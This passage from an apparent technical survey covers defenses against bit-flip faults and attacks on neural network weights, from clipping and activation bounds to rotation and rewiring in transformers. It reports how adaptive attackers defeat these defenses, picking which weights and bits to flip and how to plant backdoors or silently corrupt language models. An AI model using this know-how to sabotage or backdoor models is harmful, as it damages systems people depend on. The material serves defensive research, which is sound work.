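In a simplified example without rounding, a group of eight weights is stored as the integers 3, −5, 8, −1, 6, −9, 4 and 2, which have a mean of 1. If the clipping limit is 10, every weight is within the limit, so reconstruction changes nothing.

Now suppose an attacker flips the top bit of −1, turning it into 127. The mean rises to 17. Clipping limits the corrupted weight to 27, but it also raises six of the other weights to 7 because they are now too far below the mean. The group becomes 7, 7, 8, 27, 7, 7, 7 and 7. Clipping has replaced one error of 128 with seven errors of at most 28, which reduces the total squared error by a factor of about 13. However, it has also removed most of the differences between the weights.

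*Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) tested weight reconstruction against a backdoor attack designed for Rowhammer. On an undefended ResNet-32, flipping 95 bits gave the attack a success rate of 91.5%. With reconstruction in place, the rate fell to 32.9% when the attacker did not know about the defense, but rose to 94.0% when the attacker included it in the search for bits to flip.

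Reconstruction fails against an adaptive attack. It follows fixed rules, so an attacker can run the same steps and choose flips that still work after them. The group mean may even help the attacker, since enough flips in one group can shift all the weights in that group.

The loss of clean accuracy is harder to determine. *Don't Knock!* reports 97.8% test accuracy after the attack on the undefended network and 91.0% with reconstruction, a difference of nearly seven points. If the network was a CIFAR-10 classifier, the 97.8% may be a misprint and the real loss much smaller, because Park and colleagues measured only 92.8% for an intact 8-bit ResNet-32.

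*DNN-Defender* (2023), which proposes a hardware defense instead, criticizes weight reconstruction for requiring computationally intensive training or worsening performance. Reconstruction also adds work at inference, because it has to process the weights again after any flip it is meant to repair. If a program reconstructed them once and kept the result in memory, an attacker could flip bits in that copy. The extra work should be relatively small for a convolution, which uses each weight at many positions in an image. It would matter more in a language model that produces one word at a time and uses each weight once per word.

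*Crossfire* uses a narrower repair based on the range of the weights. It detects altered weights with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes when the data change, and then tries to restore them. In its example, all the original weights in a layer lie between −50 and 60, and a damaged weight has become −58. Clearing the top bit gives 70, which is still outside the range, so the program also clears the next bit and keeps the result, 6, which is within the range.

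The example works because the layer leaves part of the 8-bit range unused. For any integer from −64 to 63, the top two bits are equal, so flipping only one of them always produces a number outside that range. A range check would catch every such flip, even without the hash. An attacker who knew about the check could flip both bits, turning 20 into −44, or flip the next bit down, changing the weight by 32 steps. With the unused range, an attacker therefore needs two flips instead of one to cause a large error, but the weights are coarser.

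### Clipping weights and learning the range

Weight clipping limits the size of every weight during training. With a limit of 0.5, the network uses 0.5 in place of any larger weight and −0.5 in place of any weight below −0.5. Clipping during training lets the other weights adjust, whereas clipping a finished network would damage it. A top-bit flip then changes a weight by about 0.5 instead of by the size of a rare large weight.

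The difficulty with clipping weights is choosing the limit. *Robust Quantization for Enhanced Energy Efficiency and Bit Error Tolerance in DNNs*, a master's thesis by Chitsaz Zade Allaf (2023), summarizes CIFAR-10 results for two earlier clipping methods. One used aggressive clipping and lost less than 3.3% accuracy at a bit error rate of 1%. The other set a separate limit for each layer, based on that layer's weight statistics, and lost less than 2.3%. Both methods also lowered accuracy when there were no bit errors.

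Chitsaz Zade Allaf makes the limit, α, something the network learns for each layer. The method, called weight clipping-aware training, repeats these steps after setting a starting value for α from the mean and spread of the layer's weights:

1. It clips the layer's weights to the range from −α to α.
2. It quantizes them in the usual way, with α in place of the layer's largest weight.
3. It runs the network and adds a penalty to the loss that is proportional to the sum of the α values of all layers.
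4. It adjusts both the weights and the α values to reduce this total.

The loss keeps α large enough for the network to work, while the penalty pushes it down. The program can also flip random bits during training, which is a separate technique.

Stored weights outside the range have an exact gradient of zero. If α is 1 and a stored weight is 1.5, for example, the network uses 1, so a small change to the 1.5 has no effect. Training with the exact gradient would leave the weight at 1.5 and could correct the resulting error only by widening the range, which makes bit flips more harmful. Chitsaz Zade Allaf instead computes the gradient as if the weight had not been clipped, so training can move it back inside the range.

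The best weight range depends on how many bit errors the designer expects. Chitsaz Zade Allaf showed this with a handwritten-digit classifier that had one hidden layer of 100 units. As the bit error rate rose, the weight range that gave the lowest loss became narrower.

A rough calculation gives the same pattern. For 8-bit weights that follow a bell curve, the total squared error is the sum of the errors from clipping, rounding and random flips. It is smallest at these limits:

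| Bit error rate | Best limit, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 |
| 0.01% | 3.2 |
| 0.1% | 2.6 |
| 1% | 1.9 |

A tight limit is worthwhile only when errors are common, or when an attacker deliberately causes the worst ones. The calculation also assumes fixed weights. Training with the limit in place should allow tighter limits, because the remaining weights can adjust to compensate for the lost ones.

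The thesis reports that learned ranges made ResNets with 4-bit and 8-bit weights more tolerant of random flips than earlier training methods did. It also reports better resistance to flips chosen by an attacker, which is stronger evidence of security than tolerance of random flips.

Giving smaller groups of weights their own scales can narrow the range without clipping. *SANAI* (2026), a defense that hides error-correcting data in the weights, uses a separate scale for each output channel. If one channel's largest weight is 0.1 and the layer's is 0.8, a top-bit flip in that channel changes a weight by about 0.1, rather than the 0.8 it would with a single scale for the layer. The drawback is that there are more scales to protect.

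### Why a narrower range would help

It is not obvious why limiting the range of weights should help against bit flips. *SANAI* notes that flipping the sign bit moves a weight by half of its range. This is true whether the range is wide or narrow. If a designer halves every weight in a layer, the scale also halves and the stored integers stay the same. A flip then causes half the error, but the signal is also half as strong.

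In most ResNets, a normalization layer follows each convolution and rescales its output to a standard size. If all the weights are halved and the normalization layers' stored statistics are adjusted to match, the network gives exactly the same answers as the original, even when the same bits are flipped in the stored integers of both. Making all the weights smaller is therefore no defense in these networks. A learned α can also shrink without making the network any safer, because the penalty on α falls if all of a layer's weights shrink together.

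Clipping can help only by changing the shape of the weight distribution. It shrinks the largest weights and barely changes typical ones, so the change caused by a bit flip becomes smaller relative to a typical weight. One explanation for the resulting robustness is that the network's output then depends on many weights rather than a few large ones.

The next table illustrates this idea for a unit with 576 inputs of similar size and 8-bit weights. In the first row, the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the largest weight in the layer is 4. The second and third rows clip that curve. The typical weight is the root mean square. The third column gives the number of weights at the limit that would produce an equally strong output, a rough measure of how widely the output is spread across the weights. The last column compares the typical error from random flips with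 the unit's typical output.

| Weights | Top-bit flip, relative to a typical weight | Equivalent number of weights at the limit | Error at a 1% bit error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight 4 | 4.0 | 36 | 47% |
| Clipped at 2 | 2.1 | 133 | 24% |
| Clipped at 1 | 1.4 | 297 | 16% |
| All the same size | 1.0 | 576 | 12% |

Relative errors shrink by at most a factor of four in this example, so an attacker would need at most four times as many flips if the damage from each flip simply added up. Park and colleagues' tests imply gains of 1.6 and about 2 for clustering, which fit this range because clustering only partly evens out the weights. Networks with a few extremely large weights have more to gain.

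The higher accuracy of clustered 4-bit networks supports the same conclusion. Rounding errors, like the errors caused by bit flips, grow with the largest weight, so the rise in accuracy suggests that typical weights became larger relative to the largest one. The large loss of accuracy from clustering on ImageNet is also consistent with this conclusion, because a network that already needs most of its weights for a hard task can't spread the computation much more evenly among them.

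None of this shows that clipping forces a network to spread its computation across more weights. The argument that it does is that the training loss keeps falling as the correct class's score pulls further ahead of the others, and a network without large weights can widen that gap by combining more medium-sized ones. But the network can also widen it by enlarging the scale factors in its normalization layers, which weight clipping doesn't limit.

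That escape is less complete in the last layer, where no normalization follows and the scores decide the answer. A flip there has to overcome an absolute gap between scores, so making the change from each flip smaller may help the defender directly. This could be why clustering raised the number of flips TA-LBF needed by 3.4 to 6.9 times, more than it did for the untargeted attacks, since TA-LBF changes only last-layer weights. This is only a conjecture, because the network could still send larger activations into the last layer.

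A more direct test would compare how many weights a network depends on heavily before and after clipping. *SANAI* scored every weight of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by how much damage attacking that weight could do, and found the damage concentrated in the top 1% of weights. If clipping makes a network more robust by spreading its computation over more weights, that share should be larger in a clipped network with the same clean accuracy. If the clipped network were more robust but the share stayed the same, this explanation would be wrong.

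The table also assumes that all inputs to a unit are of similar size. Limits on the weights don't prevent an unusually large activation from amplifying the effect of a flip.

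## Clipping activations

An activation bound limits each layer's outputs instead of its weights. A flipped weight stays wrong in memory, but the network replaces any output that is too large before it reaches the next layer.

Many image classifiers need such a check because their activation function, ReLU, has no upper limit. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose an FP32 weight of 0.25 multiplies an input of 2, which normally adds 0.5 to the unit's sum. If the weight's top exponent bit flips, the weight becomes 8.5 × 10^37 and the product 1.7 × 10^38. ReLU passes this huge value on, and it dominates the sum of every unit that receives it. In a convolution, one such flip can ruin a whole feature map, the grid of outputs that one filter produces.

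### Finding the normal range

Setting up the bounds takes three steps:

1. Run the intact network on clean data and record the largest and smallest activations at each point to be protected.
2. Choose thresholds from these records, either one pair per layer or separate ones for each channel or neuron.
3. Insert a check at each point that replaces any value outside its range.

*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) introduced Ranger, which profiles 20% of the training data and uses the largest value in each layer as that layer's threshold. This took about an hour for VGG16 on ImageNet. When the network then ran without faults on 50,000 new images, only five produced a value above a threshold.

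The thresholds have to differ between layers. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the largest normal activation ranged from about 1 to 45 across the layers of ResNet-50 and from 20 to 360 in VGG-16.

Checking values only at the activation functions can let large errors from other operations through. Chen and colleagues give the example of a layer with a bound of 10, followed by a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each patch, and then a layer with a bound of 1,000. If an error in the pooling step turns 2 into 1,026, the next check reduces it only to 1,000. Ranger therefore applies the first bound again after pooling, which reduces the value to 10.

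ReLUMax, from *Transient Fault Tolerant Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2024), records the largest value each activation function produces during training, so it doesn't need a separate profiling run. After training, the network sets any larger value to zero.

*FT-ClipAct* (2019) also sets large values to zero, but its thresholds can differ from the profiled maximums. It measures accuracy at several random fault rates and tunes each threshold to increase the area under the curve of accuracy against fault rate. A lower threshold catches more errors but may also remove correct values.

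Chen and colleagues measured this trade-off on a network that predicts steering angles. With bounds at the largest profiled values, 2.23% of faults moved the predicted angle by more than 120 degrees. Bounds that covered only 99.9% of the profiled values cut this to 0.27%, but they also made the network less accurate without faults. The average error rose only from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees, while the root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes more weight, rose from 6.1 to 8.6 degrees. Chen and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal, but the tighter bounds seem to have hurt most in unusual situations, where steering errors are most dangerous.

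### What replaces a bad value

Geissler and colleagues compared five replacement rules. In the versions below, the lower bound is zero and T is the upper bound:

- **Ranger** holds the value at T.
- **Clipper** sets it to zero, as FT-ClipAct does.
- **FmapRescale** replaces a large value x with T · (x − min) / (max − min), where min and max are the smallest and largest values in the damaged feature map.
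- **Backflip** guesses which bit flipped. A value above T · 2^64 can only come from a top exponent bit, so the original was below 2 and the rule restores zero. Values between 2T and T · 2^64 become 2, and values between T and 2T become T.
- **FmapAvg** takes the average of the layer's undamaged feature maps at the same position.

The next table applies these rules to a feature map with four positions, a bound of 10 and correct values of 2, 6, 4 and 3. In the middle column, the weight of 0.25 has become 8.5 × 10^37, and its inputs at the four positions are 0, 1, 2 and 3. In the last column, the weights are intact, but a flip in a lower exponent bit has turned the activation 3 into 48. The undamaged maps average 1, 2, 3 and 1.

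| Rule | After a flip in a weight | After a flip in one activation |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 2, 8.5 × 10^37, 1.7 × 10^38, 2.6 × 10^38 | 2, 6, 4, 48 |
| Ranger | 2, 10, 10, 10 | 2, 6, 4, 10 |
| Clipper | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 6, 4, 0 |
| FmapRescale | 2, 3.3, 6.7, 10 | 2, 6, 4, 10 |
| Backflip | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 6, 4, 2 |
| FmapAvg | 2, 2, 3, 1 | 2, 6, 4, 1 |

After the weight flip, Ranger leaves the feature map at its maximum almost everywhere, as if the filter had found its pattern across the image. Clipper sets most of the filter's outputs to zero, which is usually a smaller error because most activations are small. FmapRescale produces a map that looks plausible, but its values follow the input that the damaged weight multiplies (1, 2, 3) instead of the filter's correct output (6, 4, 3).

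### Zero or the limit?

Geissler and colleagues tested the rules on ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet, using FP32 weights and 1,000 ImageNet images. They counted silent errors, in which a fault makes the network misclassify an image without crashing or producing an invalid number.

Without protection, flipping one random bit of a 32-bit weight caused a silent error 1.8% to 2.4% of the time, and flipping one in an activation did so 1.3% to 1.6% of the time. The comparison of rules used only flips of sign and exponent bits, which raised these rates about fourfold. Ten such flips caused silent errors for at least 50% of images when they were in weights and at least 32% when they were in activations.

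| Rule | Silent errors from weight flips | Silent errors from activation flips |
|---|---|---|
| Clipper, Backflip | about 1% or less | below 0.5% |
| FmapAvg | about 1% or less | weaker with ten flips |
| Ranger | much higher, especially in VGG-16 and AlexNet | low, except in AlexNet |
| FmapRescale | between Ranger and Clipper | highest of the five |

None of the rules reliably repairs infinities and invalid numbers, which appear when several huge values combine. With ten weight flips, these still occurred in 22% of runs on VGG-16 and 26% on AlexNet. A program can at least detect them and stop.

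Chen and colleagues recommend holding values at the limit instead. When they set values to zero in VGG16, the network misclassified three of the five images that exceeded a bound without any fault, though that is only three mistakes in 50,000 images. Their main experiments also involved a different kind of fault. They assumed error correction protects the memory and flipped bits only in the results of calculations, where a fault initially corrupts one value. In those tests, Ranger cut the average rate of silent errors in six classifiers from 14.92% to 0.44%, with no loss of clean accuracy.

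A bit-flip attack on stored weights is closer to the case in the middle column of the worked example, so setting out-of-range values to zero is the better choice for image classifiers with floating-point weights. Both rules add little computation. Ranger added 0.53% to the number of arithmetic operations and raised the average running time from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds. In PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, setting out-of-range values to zero takes three operations, while holding them at the limit takes one.

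The checks can also detect errors. In tests by Geissler and colleagues, an out-of-range activation accompanied about 99% or more of the silent errors from random weight flips, and false alarms were rare. However, nearly all of those errors came from flips in the top exponent bits, so the result provides little evidence about formats without exponent bits.

### A bound for every neuron

A single threshold per layer is loose for most of the layer's neurons, because their normal maxima differ widely. Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues (2021), in *FitAct*, give every neuron its own threshold λ and learn it after ordinary training. A hard cutoff has no useful gradient with respect to λ, so they replace it with a smooth one. For positive x, the function can be written as

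f(x) = x / (1 + e^(k(x − λ)))

where k sets how steep the cutoff is. If λ is 5 and k is 10, an activation of 4 stays almost exactly 4, and an activation of 6 drops to about 0.0003. The second training stage leaves the weights alone. It starts each λ at the neuron's largest normal activation and adds a penalty proportional to the mean of λ², which pushes the thresholds down until accuracy begins to suffer. For ResNet50 this took 21 minutes, compared with 340 for the original training.

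Ghavami and colleagues flipped random bits in CIFAR-10 networks and compared their method with Ranger and FT-ClipAct. At a bit error rate of 3 × 10^−6, which is about 2,300 flips in a ResNet50 of 23.5 million weights, accuracy was:

| Network | No faults | FitAct | FT-ClipAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 95.0% | 84.8% | 52.5% |
| VGG16 | 93.6% | 90.3% | 61.6% |

Ranger gave almost no protection at this rate. Ghavami and colleagues attribute this to how it replaces out-of-range values with a limit, because a large positive limit still propagates through the network. That agrees with the weight-fault results of Geissler and colleagues. FitAct's extra precision slowed inference by 5% to 11% and increased memory use by 1% to 5%.

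The weights in this test were 32-bit fixed-point numbers with 15 bits for the whole-number part, so one flip could change a weight by thousands. Bounding activations works best against such large errors.

*FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a study of clipping in language models, reports that Zhan et al. also limit the outputs of activation functions to counter random memory errors.

Rankings of these methods depend on how researchers simulate faults. *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* (2024) compared Ranger with two replacement activation functions, Adaptive Clipper and ReLU6, which caps its output at 6. For MobileNet V2, Adaptive Clipper performed best when the faults were flipped bits in the network's numbers, while ReLU6 performed best when the faults were errors in the processor's instructions. Without any faults, accuracy ranged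 from 72.8% to 84.1% with the replacement functions, compared with 81.3% for both the original network and Ranger.

### Language models

Clipping is harder in language models because some of their correct activations are very large. *Rotated Robustness* traced severe failures in OPT-125M to one input channel that reaches about 6, while the channels around it stay within about 0.2 of zero. A single bound for the whole layer has to allow 6, so an ordinary channel could grow to about 30 times its normal size without being clipped. A bound of 0.2 would cut off the large channel's correct values. Separate bounds for each channel would avoid this problem.

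Large errors are especially harmful just before a transformer's normalization layers, which rescale a whole list of activations by its standard deviation. *ReaLM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one error raised the standard deviation from 2.83 to 6.30. Normalization would then shrink every correct value to less than half its proper size. Layers that feed directly into normalization were much more sensitive to errors than other layers.

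Ranger misses many layers in a transformer because it checks only activation functions and the pooling or reshaping steps after them, and those layers have no activation function of their own. Sun and colleagues protect a layer if no activation function or scaling step comes between it and the next layer of weights. The layers they protect include the ones that Xie and colleagues found most sensitive.

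Profiling a language model also takes a long time. Sun and colleagues report 4.7 to 217.5 hours on an NVIDIA A100. The owner of a model may not have suitable data either. When Sun and colleagues took bounds for one set of questions from unrelated datasets, the share of correct answers fell by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points even without faults. They used only 50 questions, so the size of this loss is uncertain. But unprotected models gave wrong answers after only 0.9% to 3% of single random flips, so a badly profiled bound could do as much harm as the faults it is meant to stop.

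FT2 sets its bounds at run time by recording the smallest and largest values in each protected layer while the model produces its first token (a word or part of a word). It doubles these limits and applies them to the rest of the answer. It sets any value beyond a limit to that limit rather than to zero, because zeroing a correct but unusually large activation would itself be a serious error.

Sun and colleagues tested FT2 on seven models with 1.5 to 7.6 billion parameters, injecting one computation fault per answer:

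| Protection | Average rate of silent errors |
|---|---|
| Ranger | 2.83% |
| Global Clipper | 2.61% |
| MaxiMals | 0.81% |
| FT2 | 0.25% |
| FT2 with bounds profiled in advance | 0.20% |

Global Clipper and MaxiMals are earlier clipping methods designed for image transformers. FT2 made the models 3.4% slower on average and 8.9% slower at worst.

FT2 is poorly suited to defending weights against bit-flip attacks. Sun and colleagues assume that memory is protected and that a fault lasts for only one calculation, so a fault is unlikely to occur during the first token. A flipped weight is wrong from the first token on, so FT2 would record the abnormal activations it causes as normal and set its bound at double their values. The version with bounds profiled in advance is safer against faults in stored weights.

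### Flips that an attacker chooses

These accuracy and silent-error figures all come from tests with random faults. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) tested Ranger against deliberately placed flips in six 8-bit image classifiers. Ranger did not lower the attack's success rate on any of them.

The CoarseHammer attack flips bits in a network's biases rather than its 8-bit weights. Biases are numbers that a layer adds to its sums, and 8-bit networks usually store them as 32-bit integers. A network adds the same bias to every output of a channel, so flipping one of the bias's high bits can push the whole channel to its limit on every image. Under ideal conditions for the attacker, at least 81.5% of attempts on each network reduced accuracy to chance, and the successful ones typically took 24 flips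 or fewer.

Ranger failed because these networks already clip their activations. A layer that passes on 8-bit integers has to cut off anything outside the 8-bit range, and in 91% of the activation layers Ranger's bounds were the two ends of that range. No value in those layers could exceed the bounds, so setting excess values to zero would not have helped either. Abumandour and colleagues also tried stricter bounds for each channel, applied after every operation. These lowered the attack's success rate on ResNet50 from 89.8% to 66.5%, but on the other five networks it stayed at 96.8% or higher.

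Chen and colleagues expected Ranger to remain effective at 8 bits because they reasoned that a harmful fault must cause a large deviation, but they tested it only down to 16 bits. The CoarseHammer result shows that a channel stuck at a permitted value can also be harmful.

Flips in 8-bit weights are probably even harder to detect. In the earlier example, a unit has 576 bell-curve weights, the largest of them 4, and inputs of size 1. Its sums typically lie within about 24 of zero, and the largest in a long profiling run could exceed 100. A top-bit flip shifts the sum by only about 4, so the check would almost never detect it. Progressive bit search can still ruin such a network by combining several of these shifts.

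Clipping also offers little protection at the last layer. Chen and colleagues left that layer out of their fault tests because its values are the class scores, and they found that restricting those scores did not prevent errors. TBT and TA-LBF, the targeted attacks that did well against binary networks, change weights in this layer. A bound on the layer's inputs could weaken a backdoor trigger that relies on extreme activations, but an attacker who knows the bound can design a trigger that stays below it.

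Other attacks may not need extreme values. Guo and colleagues broke language models with single flips that left the changed weight within its layer's normal range, though they did not report the resulting activations. *TFL* describes SilentStriker, which makes a language model misbehave while its text stays fluent. Fluent text suggests that most activations remain normal. No test has confirmed this, but a defender should not count on a range check to catch such an attack.

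### Bounds stored in memory

The thresholds are stored numbers too, so bit flips can corrupt them, and a whole layer may depend on one threshold. In FP32, every number from 2 upward has a 1 in its top exponent bit. Flipping that bit in a threshold of 10 divides it by 2^128, leaving almost zero. Under either rule, the check would then erase every positive activation in the layer. The defense may therefore add a number whose corruption does more damage than corrupting any single number in the original network.

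Ghavami and colleagues included the thresholds among the numbers that could flip, so their results already reflect this risk for random faults. Each of their thresholds also controls only one neuron. A flipped bound is more dangerous when one pair covers a whole layer, but having so few bounds makes them easier to protect. FT2's bounds take at most 512 bytes, so a program could keep several copies and compare them before each use, or write the bounds into its code, although an attacker may be able to flip bits there too.

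## Rotating and rewiring transformer layers

Two defenses for transformers change which activations the stored weights multiply. They act before a large activation amplifies the error from a flipped weight, whereas a range check acts only afterward.

### Why a few bits matter so much

A linear layer in a transformer computes Y = XW. Each row of X holds one token's activations, and W holds the weights. If a flip changes the weight between input channel r and output c by δ, the output changes by

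error in output c = δ · x_r

The same flip can therefore be harmless or disastrous, depending on which channel the weight multiplies. OPT-125M's outlier channel reaches about 6, so a flip that changes its weight by 0.5 shifts the output by up to about 3. The neighboring channels stay within 0.2 of zero, so the same change to one of their weights shifts the output by at most 0.1.

*Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen) demonstrates the danger with single bit flips. Flipping the top bit of one 8-bit weight that multiplies an outlier channel raised OPT-125M's perplexity from 25 to about 2,480. One flip raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 5.2 to about 21,800 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 6.1 to about 428,000. The weight's input channel had the highest peak activation in its layer in the two larger models, and the second highest of 768 in OPT-125M. These three hand-picked cases fit the explanation, but they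 don't show how often flipping a weight on an outlier channel is harmless.

Bits this dangerous are rare. OPT-125M has about 680 million bits in its linear layers, so a bit error rate of 3 × 10^−4 flips about 200,000 of them. An earlier version of *Rotated Robustness* reports that perplexity rose above 100 in 5.35% of 2,000 random trials at this rate. If a single bit caused each failure, only about 180 of the 680 million bits can raise perplexity that far on their own.

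An attacker can easily find weights that multiply outlier inputs, because the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is proportional to the weight's input. The outlier that amplifies the damage from a bit flip also raises the weight's gradient, which the attacker uses to rank targets.

Outliers are common in newer models too. *OCGQuant* (2026) found that in Llama 3 and Qwen3 they stay in a small set of channels and persist from token to token, so a flipped weight that multiplies one does damage on almost every token. *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) describes a second kind that is much larger but appears only on particular tokens.

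### Spreading a large input

Rotation removes outliers without changing what the layer computes. It uses an orthogonal matrix Q, which gives the identity matrix when multiplied by its transpose Qᵀ (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped). Inserting the pair between X and W therefore changes nothing:

XW = X(QQᵀ)W = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The defender computes QᵀW once, quantizes it and stores it in place of W. When the model runs, it multiplies the activations by Q and then by the stored weights. The output is the same except for rounding, but a flipped weight now multiplies a rotated activation.

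The simplest useful rotation mixes two channels:

(x, y) → ((x + y)/√2, (x − y)/√2)

A rotation can turn the activations (a, 0) into two equal values of a/√2. Suppose the activations are (6, 0) and the weights are (0.3, 0.1), which gives an output of 1.8. After rotation, the activations are (4.24, 4.24) and the stored weights are (0.283, 0.141), and the output is still 1.8. A bit flip that changes the first weight by 0.5 shifts the output by 3 in the original layer and by 2.12 in the rotated one.

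However, rotation makes the second weight more dangerous. A flip there used to have no effect because its input was zero, but now it also shifts the output by 2.12. The expected squared error from random flips depends on the length of the activation vector, which rotation preserves. Unless the range of the weights changes, rotation therefore leaves the expected squared error unchanged and replaces a few catastrophic bits with many mildly harmful ones.

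Rotation may shrink the range of the weights a little as well. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024), a method for compressing language models, uses the fact that rotation also evens out the weights. When the largest weight is smaller, a top-bit flip causes a smaller change.

### Mixing the worst channels most

Repeating the two-channel step for d rounds spreads a value a in one channel into 2^d values of size a · 2^(−d/2). Each value is 35% of the original size after three rounds and 1.6% after twelve.

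Mixing every channel this deeply takes time, so Liu and Chen set the depth by how large each channel gets. Their method, RoR, needs no retraining:

1. Run the model on sample text and record the largest absolute value in each input channel. This is the channel's sensitivity.
2. Sort the channels by sensitivity. Those above a threshold get the deepest mixing, those below a set fraction of the threshold (called β) get the shallowest, and the rest fall in between.
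3. Combine the sorting, the mixing and a fixed pattern of sign changes into one rotation Q. Rotate the weights and quantize them again to 8 bits.
4. Apply the same rotation to the activations whenever the model runs.

With eight channels, the depths could be 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The first round mixes only channels 1 and 2, the second mixes 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, and the third mixes each of the first four channels with one of the last four. The table shows one set of activations as it passes through the rounds.

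| Channel | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.38 | 2.96 | 2.23 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 4.10 | 2.97 | 2.03 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 3.24 | 2.36 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.83 | 1.86 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.95 |
| 6 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 2.17 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.22 |
| 8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 2.14 |

The largest value has dropped from 6 to 2.36. The outlier alone would leave 6/√8 = 2.12 in every channel, and the small activations account for the differences. The plan takes seven two-channel steps, whereas putting all eight channels through all three rounds would take twelve.

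The reduction of 2^(−d/2) applies to one channel's contribution, and several contributions can add up. If channels 1 and 2 both held 6 on the same token, each would contribute ±2.12 to every channel, and their signs would match in four of the eight. Those four would hold ±4.24, so the largest activation would shrink by only 29%.

### Moving work to idle connections

Forget and Rewire (FaR) also divides a large input among several weights, but by copying weights. In *Forget and Rewire*, Nazari, Makrani and colleagues (2024) observe that many neurons in a transformer produce activations close to zero. The weights that multiply those activations contribute almost nothing, so a defender can reuse them.

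Suppose a unit has the inputs 4, 0 and 3 and the weights 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3. Its output is 2 + 0 − 0.9 = 1.1. FaR changes it in three steps:

1. It uses gradients on a batch of sample data to find the most critical weight, here 0.5, and a connection from a nearly dead neuron, here the second.
2. It disconnects the dead neuron ("forget") and overwrites its weight with a copy of the critical one. The weights are now 0.5, 0.5 and −0.3.
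3. It splits the large input between the two copies ("rewire"), so the inputs become 2, 2 and 3.

The output is still 1 + 1 − 0.9 = 1.1. A change of 0.5 in the first weight now shifts the output by 1 instead of 2, and the third weight is now the most vulnerable. The program then recomputes the gradients and repeats the process. The division factor determines how many idle connections share one critical weight's contribution to the output.

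For the weights it covers, copying reduces the error from one flip more than rotation does. Dividing an input among k identical copies cuts the error by a factor of k, while rotating it across k channels cuts it by a factor of √k. But copying uses up idle connections and protects only one critical weight at a time, and an outlier channel in a language model feeds thousands of weights. If that channel is 30 times as large as its neighbors, dividing it by five or six still leaves it at least five times as large.

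Nazari and colleagues tested three kinds of attacker. A basic attacker searches for bits on an unprotected copy of the model. An expert can read the protected model's gradients but does not have the rewiring plan. An oracle has both the gradients and the plan. The table shows how many flips the basic and expert attackers needed to lower the accuracy of small image transformers by about 27 to 37 points. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

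| Data | Basic attacker, without → with FaR | Expert attacker, without → with FaR |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 75 → 282 | 38 → 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 112 → 371 | 86 → 210 |
| CIFAR-100 | 108 → 562 | 89 → 370 |

The gain was much smaller against the oracle, the adaptive attacker, which needed 1.68 times as many flips to cause a 10-point loss. Unprotected versions of the small networks lost 10 points after 13 to 19 flips on average, so if the same ratio applies to them, an oracle would need about 22 to 32 flips, well within a budget of 50. Nazari and colleagues consider oracles very rare because the defender can store the rewiring plan securely, so the larger gains depend on keeping that plan secret.

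The method lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 to 2 points. Choosing the connections took between 9 and 237 hours, and the largest model had 334 million parameters. Heavy rewiring also made the image models easier to fool with altered inputs, a separate kind of attack.

### Rotation and rewiring under the same attack

Liu and Chen compared RoR with FaR and with their own implementation of QuaRot's rotation, using 8-bit weights for all three. They counted a model as failed when its perplexity on Wikipedia text exceeded 100.

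Under random flips, the undefended Qwen2.5-7B failed in 3.4% of trials. None of the models protected by RoR failed in 1,000 trials each. A true failure rate of up to about 0.3% could still produce no failures in 1,000 trials, so we can safely conclude only that rotation made failures at least ten times rarer. The earlier version of the paper, which used a different rotation aimed at individual outliers, reported a failure rate of 0.1% on OPT-125M, compared with 5.35% without a defense. With FaR, the failure rate on OPT-125M was 5.4%, although FaR eliminated failures on Qwen2.5-7B.

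The methods differed more clearly when the flips were chosen. Liu and Chen ran progressive bit search for up to 100 flips on each of eight language models. Undefended models failed after 2 to 18 flips, and every model with FaR failed within 46. RoR withstood at least as many flips as every other method on all eight models. The next table gives perplexity under RoR for four of the models.

| Model | After 30 flips | After 50 flips | After 75 flips | After 100 flips |
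|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 42.4 | 64.8 | 93.9 | 139.4 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

The two larger models hardly changed, but OPT-125M failed between 75 and 100 flips, and its perplexity had more than doubled by 50. The threshold of 100 doesn't reflect that earlier loss. Because the search stopped at 100 flips, the results also don't show how many more the larger models could withstand.

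Results for small models depended heavily on β. SmolLM2-360M had a perplexity of 11 after 50 flips with β at 0.15, but about 1,350 with β at 0.30. Liu and Chen chose 0.15 for models under a billion parameters after running this same attack, so these results may be somewhat optimistic. A defender with a different small model would have to repeat the tuning.

Qwen2.5-7B also remained accurate on other tasks. With the same 100 flips applied, it still answered 71.5% of questions correctly on a four-subject part of MMLU and 84% on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physics. The search that found these flips maximized damage to text prediction, and an attacker who searched on the test questions might do more harm.

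### A compression method that protects by accident

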